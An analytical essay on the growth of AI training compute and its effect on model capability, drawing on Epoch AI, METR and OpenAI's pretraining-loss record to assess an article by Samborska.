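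Known construction plans imply slower growth than the recent trend. Epoch AI lists no site larger than Colossus 2 before October 2027, and expects Meta's Hyperion to hold the record in January 2028 with 3.7 million H100-equivalents. If the capacity of the largest site doubled every seven months from Colossus 2, it would reach about 6 million by then. A single site would reach the 20 million needed for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP around the beginning of 2029 at the recent pace, or in early 2030 at the pace of the known plans. Epoch's list covers less than half of the world's AI compute, so it may omit some large projects. Developers can also combine several sites for one run.

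Chips have also improved faster than the article's figure suggests. Samborska writes that computing speed per dollar doubles roughly every 2.5 years, while Epoch's figure for AI chips since 2023 is 1.7 years. Over five years, the first rate gives a fourfold gain and the second nearly eightfold. But Epoch's figure covers only a short period, in which performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Renters don't always benefit when chips become better value to buy. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026 because demand was high.

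### Why training runs can't keep getting longer

Part of the growth in training compute has come from longer training runs, and this part may end soon. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. But a developer who starts a very long run is committed to the methods, and largely to the chips, available at the start. A competitor who starts later with better methods and chips can finish at the same time with a better model.

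A simple model gives the best length. Suppose a developer has to finish by a fixed date, and that waiting one year to start makes each day of training *e^g* times as productive. A run that lasts *L* years then achieves an amount of training proportional to

*L* × *e*^(−*gL*)

because a longer run has to start earlier, with worse technology. This is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch assumes that algorithms improve 3 times a year and chips 1.35 times per dollar, so *g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

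On the current trend, frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. The range is wide partly because nobody knows exactly how fast algorithms improve. Faster improvement, including any due to AI itself, would make runs shorter. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the upper end of Epoch's range, the best length for a run would fall below six months.

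If training runs stopped getting 1.4 times longer each year, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5, unless developers added chips more quickly to make up for it.

### Developers' share of the chip supply

Adding chips more quickly depends on supply. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from about 6-fold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

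Training compute can't grow fivefold a year indefinitely if the chip supply grows 2.5-fold. Longer training runs raise the possible rate to 3.5-fold. The rest of the growth has to come from the largest runs using a bigger share of the world's chips, either because the leading developers get more of the supply or because they devote more of their chips to a single model.

The leading developers do have room to expand. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

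| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The total is about 6.1 million, compared with perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's computing power roughly tripled in 2025.

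In its May 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI showed how quickly this room for growth could run out. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, to 27%, 36%, 47%, 63% and, after five years, 84%. Soon after that, they would have nearly all the world's AI compute, and theirs could grow only as fast as the total. If Google, Meta and SpaceXAI expanded in the same way, this would happen sooner.

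Developers could also give their largest runs more of the compute they already have. OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between research and serving users, and Epoch AI found that final training runs use only a small fraction of companies' research compute. The 2024 study had assumed that a company might put 80% of its capacity into one run. Developers are far below that share, so they could enlarge their biggest runs severalfold without buying more chips, though this too would be a one-time gain and would leave less compute for experiments and paying customers.

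After that, faster growth would require the whole industry to spend more. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that capital spending by the largest cloud companies would reach $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. For the world's AI compute to grow fourfold each year, that spending would have to more than double annually, even with better chips. Epoch thought this feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

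Financing limits had not stopped the leading developers from increasing their compute by late 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The newsletter forecast that the leading developers' compute growth would slow within a few years, but not stop. Even if spending stayed flat, companies would keep adding chips to those they already had, and each new generation would provide more compute per dollar.

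## Whether larger inputs still make models better

Samborska's evidence that larger inputs make better models comes mainly from research on scaling laws. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, whose advice on model size Hoffmann's team later corrected, trained language models of many sizes and found that pretraining loss falls as a power of training compute:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

This assumes that the developer has enough data and chooses the best model size for the available compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A loss of 3.0 would fall to 2.67 with ten times the compute, 2.38 with a hundred times and 2.12 with a thousand times. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by a little less. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute, which is ten years of growth at the article's fourfold rate.

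### Abilities that appear suddenly

Loss only measures how well a model predicts text, and a scaling law for loss doesn't show which abilities a model will have. Samborska writes that abilities can appear abruptly as models grow, citing Wei and colleagues (2022). In one of their examples, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

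The main objection, given in a footnote to the article, is that the jump may come from how researchers score the test. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 60% of the time, independently of the others, will get the whole answer right only 0.6% of the time. At 80% per token the score is 11%, and at 95% it is 60%. The model has improved steadily, but its score appears to jump suddenly from near zero. This matters for forecasting, because a test with partial credit could reveal the improvement earlier, but it matters less to users because a sum with one wrong digit is of little use to them.

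Small models can sometimes have these abilities too. Du and colleagues (2024) note that small models trained on enough good data can beat large ones on the same tasks. Meta's LLaMA-13B, for example, outperformed GPT-3 with less than a tenth of the parameters and less training compute.

### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

The article mentions OpenAI's o1, but its charts don't show the reinforcement learning that made o1 different. In pretraining, a model learns to predict existing text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The method works especially well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

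OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Writing out this reasoning takes a lot of inference compute, since a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning uses about a hundred times as much as one that answers in 100 tokens. The compute used for reinforcement learning counts towards a model's training compute, but none of the article's charts show inference compute.

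Progress on benchmarks sped up after o1's release. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar change in three of four measures of capability. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, so progress in other fields may not have sped up as much. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but its data start only about a year before reasoning models appeared.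 Epoch also couldn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of extra inference compute, because developers increased both within a few months.

The speed-up reached companies at different times. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Some observers attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents helping with research. But nostalgebraist suggests a simpler explanation, that large-scale reinforcement learning began improving Anthropic's models later than OpenAI's. The data are sparse, but this explains why each company had only one such speed-up.

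### Why large pretraining runs disappointed in 2025

In 2025, very large pretraining runs no longer seemed worthwhile. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February, was trained with about three times as much compute as GPT-4, according to Epoch's estimates. It has an ECI score of 138, lower than the 143 of o1, which was released two months earlier. Grok 3, the product of the largest known training run at the time, scores 139.

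DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of thumb. Its ECI score is 133. Grok 3 used about 140 times as much compute and scored 6 points higher. DeepSeek gained almost 7 points by applying reinforcement learning to the same base model to make DeepSeek-R1, and this took far less compute than Grok 3. The comparison is rough because the two companies' methods differ in other ways, but it explains why developers became more interested in reinforcement learning.

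The modest gains from pretraining were consistent with the scaling laws, since Kaplan and colleagues' exponent implies that three times the compute should lower the loss by only about 5%. Comparing a new base model with a reasoning model also understates the value of pretraining, because reasoning models depend on it too. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* cites evidence from open-source projects that reinforcement learning works much better on models with more pretraining compute. A company that trains a larger base model may therefore see much of the benefit only after the later stages of training.

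### OpenAI's loss record

For years, outsiders could only guess whether pretraining at the leading companies was still improving. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki 2026), presented the company's record of pretraining loss and proposed loss as a measure that developers could use for shared safety standards. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training.

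Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate a model's loss, also called log-perplexity. For each token in a sample, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, then average the results. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has since reached losses below 0.8. The typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) therefore rose from about 37% to about 40%, and then to more than 45%.

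Most of the recent fall in loss came in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, fits two connected straight lines to the record. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's latest internal model. METR's estimates of the speed-up range from four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

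The slow early rate, 0.022 a year up to February 2026, includes a long period with almost no progress. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about 0.08, roughly equals the total drop at that rate over the whole period. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 was an exception because it was larger.

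OpenAI's models nevertheless improved a great deal in that time. Each pair in this table has similar pretraining loss:

| Earlier model | ECI | Later model | ECI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 153 | 27 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 129 | o3 (April 2025) | 147 | 18 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 138 | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 159 | 21 |

Almost all of these gains must have come from sources other than better text prediction, mainly reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The 2023–2025 record is therefore poor evidence that larger pretraining runs drive most of the progress, as a simple version of Samborska's argument holds.

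### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

Steady growth in compute can't explain the bend in OpenAI's curve. Under a power law, if compute grows by the same factor every year, loss should fall by slightly less each year. Something must have changed in how much compute OpenAI used for pretraining, in how efficiently it used it, or in the measurement.

If Kaplan and colleagues' scaling exponent applied to OpenAI's code, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.80 would take about 13 times the compute. Reaching 0.76, the level at which OpenAI says a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, would take about 37 times. These figures are only illustrative, because the exponent varies with the text and the method. A developer could also reach the same loss with less compute by improving compute efficiency, which Epoch AI estimates grows about threefold a year. If compute also grew fourfold a year,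 the combined twelvefold gain would be enough to go from 0.91 to 0.80 in about a year.

2026 is less puzzling than the years before it. Most plausibly, several years of improvements arrived together. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied its accumulated research, and then used the extra computing power it had meanwhile acquired. gw does not claim certainty, but this explanation fits the timing and size of the change well. If it is right, the steep fall is partly due to catching up and may not last.

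OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the training compute for each model. Raschka would like to see the same chart with FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from efficiency.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. The test sample is all code, and developers have trained recent models on more code, so the models may have improved faster at code than at other text. OpenAI also admits that the sample is small. The curve could also be distorted because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer makes longer tokens, each is harder to predict, and a chart that doesn't correct for this would understate progress around 2024 and make the later bend look sharper.

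Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured the loss of open-weight models on code, web text and a mixture of other data, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures correlated strongly, which makes the use of code less worrying, though there could still be a problem with OpenAI's particular sample.

Anthropic's data also suggest that the acceleration is at least partly real. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling study and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. Before 2026, Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat, as one would expect if OpenAI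 was partly catching up. But the companies used different test data, so the two curves can't be compared directly.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan also argues, as Techkoll reports, that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised ECI scores while barely changing loss, so loss leaves out much of what makes models capable.

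It is also puzzling that the faster fall in loss has not produced a matching break in the ECI or in METR's own capability index. In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model that reasons more effectively over a long answer can score higher even if its base model predicts text no better. Both indices allow flexible use of output tokens, so they capture this progress, while loss does not. If OpenAI's progress came mostly from better reasoning before 2026 and more from pretraining afterwards, the indices could have risen steadily throughout. METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

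The ECI's trend may have changed too recently to identify the break. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, nearly 12 points above the record of five months earlier. Epoch AI says this is more than expected from the earlier trend for reasoning models, but is only one data point.

### Size and scientific breakthroughs

The best way to test Samborska's contrast between larger systems and breakthroughs is to hold compute constant and measure how much models still improve. Patel and Han did this for pretraining. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public dataset and a published model recipe, including the architecture and training settings. They then trained models with different combinations, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data.

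The models' training data differed, so their losses were not comparable, and the comparison used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. At a compute budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from 2019 data to 2025 data made training 12.0 times as efficient, meaning that a developer using the older data would need about twelve times the compute to get the same results. Newer training recipes made training 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44 times.

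The gain from data does not support the article's argument about larger datasets. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on fewer than 6 billion tokens. Even the 2019 dataset had about 9 billion tokens, so the newer datasets must have helped mainly because they were better, for example because their makers had trained classifiers to select the most useful pages. This gain came from careful engineering rather than a larger input or a breakthrough in the usual sense.

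A 44-fold gain in six years is about 1.9 times a year, well below Epoch's estimate of threefold. One reason may be that the experiments were small. They used about as much computing power as the original Transformer in 2017, and GPT-4 used about two million times as much. Patel and Han expect filtering to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. They also think their experiments understate the value of better model designs, because many designs mainly make large training runs possible. For instance, techniques that keep training stable may do little for a small model but prevent a large run from failing.

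Other research has found that some improvements become more valuable with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Using small-scale experiments and a survey of other innovations, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain. They attributed most of the rest to the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. This makes the article's contrast between size and breakthroughs hard to maintain, because much of the Transformer's value appeared only when developers built larger systems, and those systems would have been much worse without it.

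Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that much algorithmic progress depends on scale, in which case it would slow considerably if training compute stopped growing.

The growth rates can still be compared for pretraining alone. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, compute accounts for about 56% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. With Patel and Han's efficiency rate of 1.9, the share is 69%. Epoch's earlier estimate of two-thirds falls in this range. Larger systems have therefore probably contributed more than better methods, as Samborska argues, but not by a wide margin.

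These shares leave out everything after pretraining. Ivanov estimated how much that matters using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate at which the best open-weight models improved overall. This suggests that about half of recent progress came from outside pretraining, though the 95% range for that share is 35 to 75% and the result may not hold for closed models. Some of that half also came from scaling, since developers have used much more compute for reinforcement learning and longer answers, but the article's charts of data and parameters would not show it.
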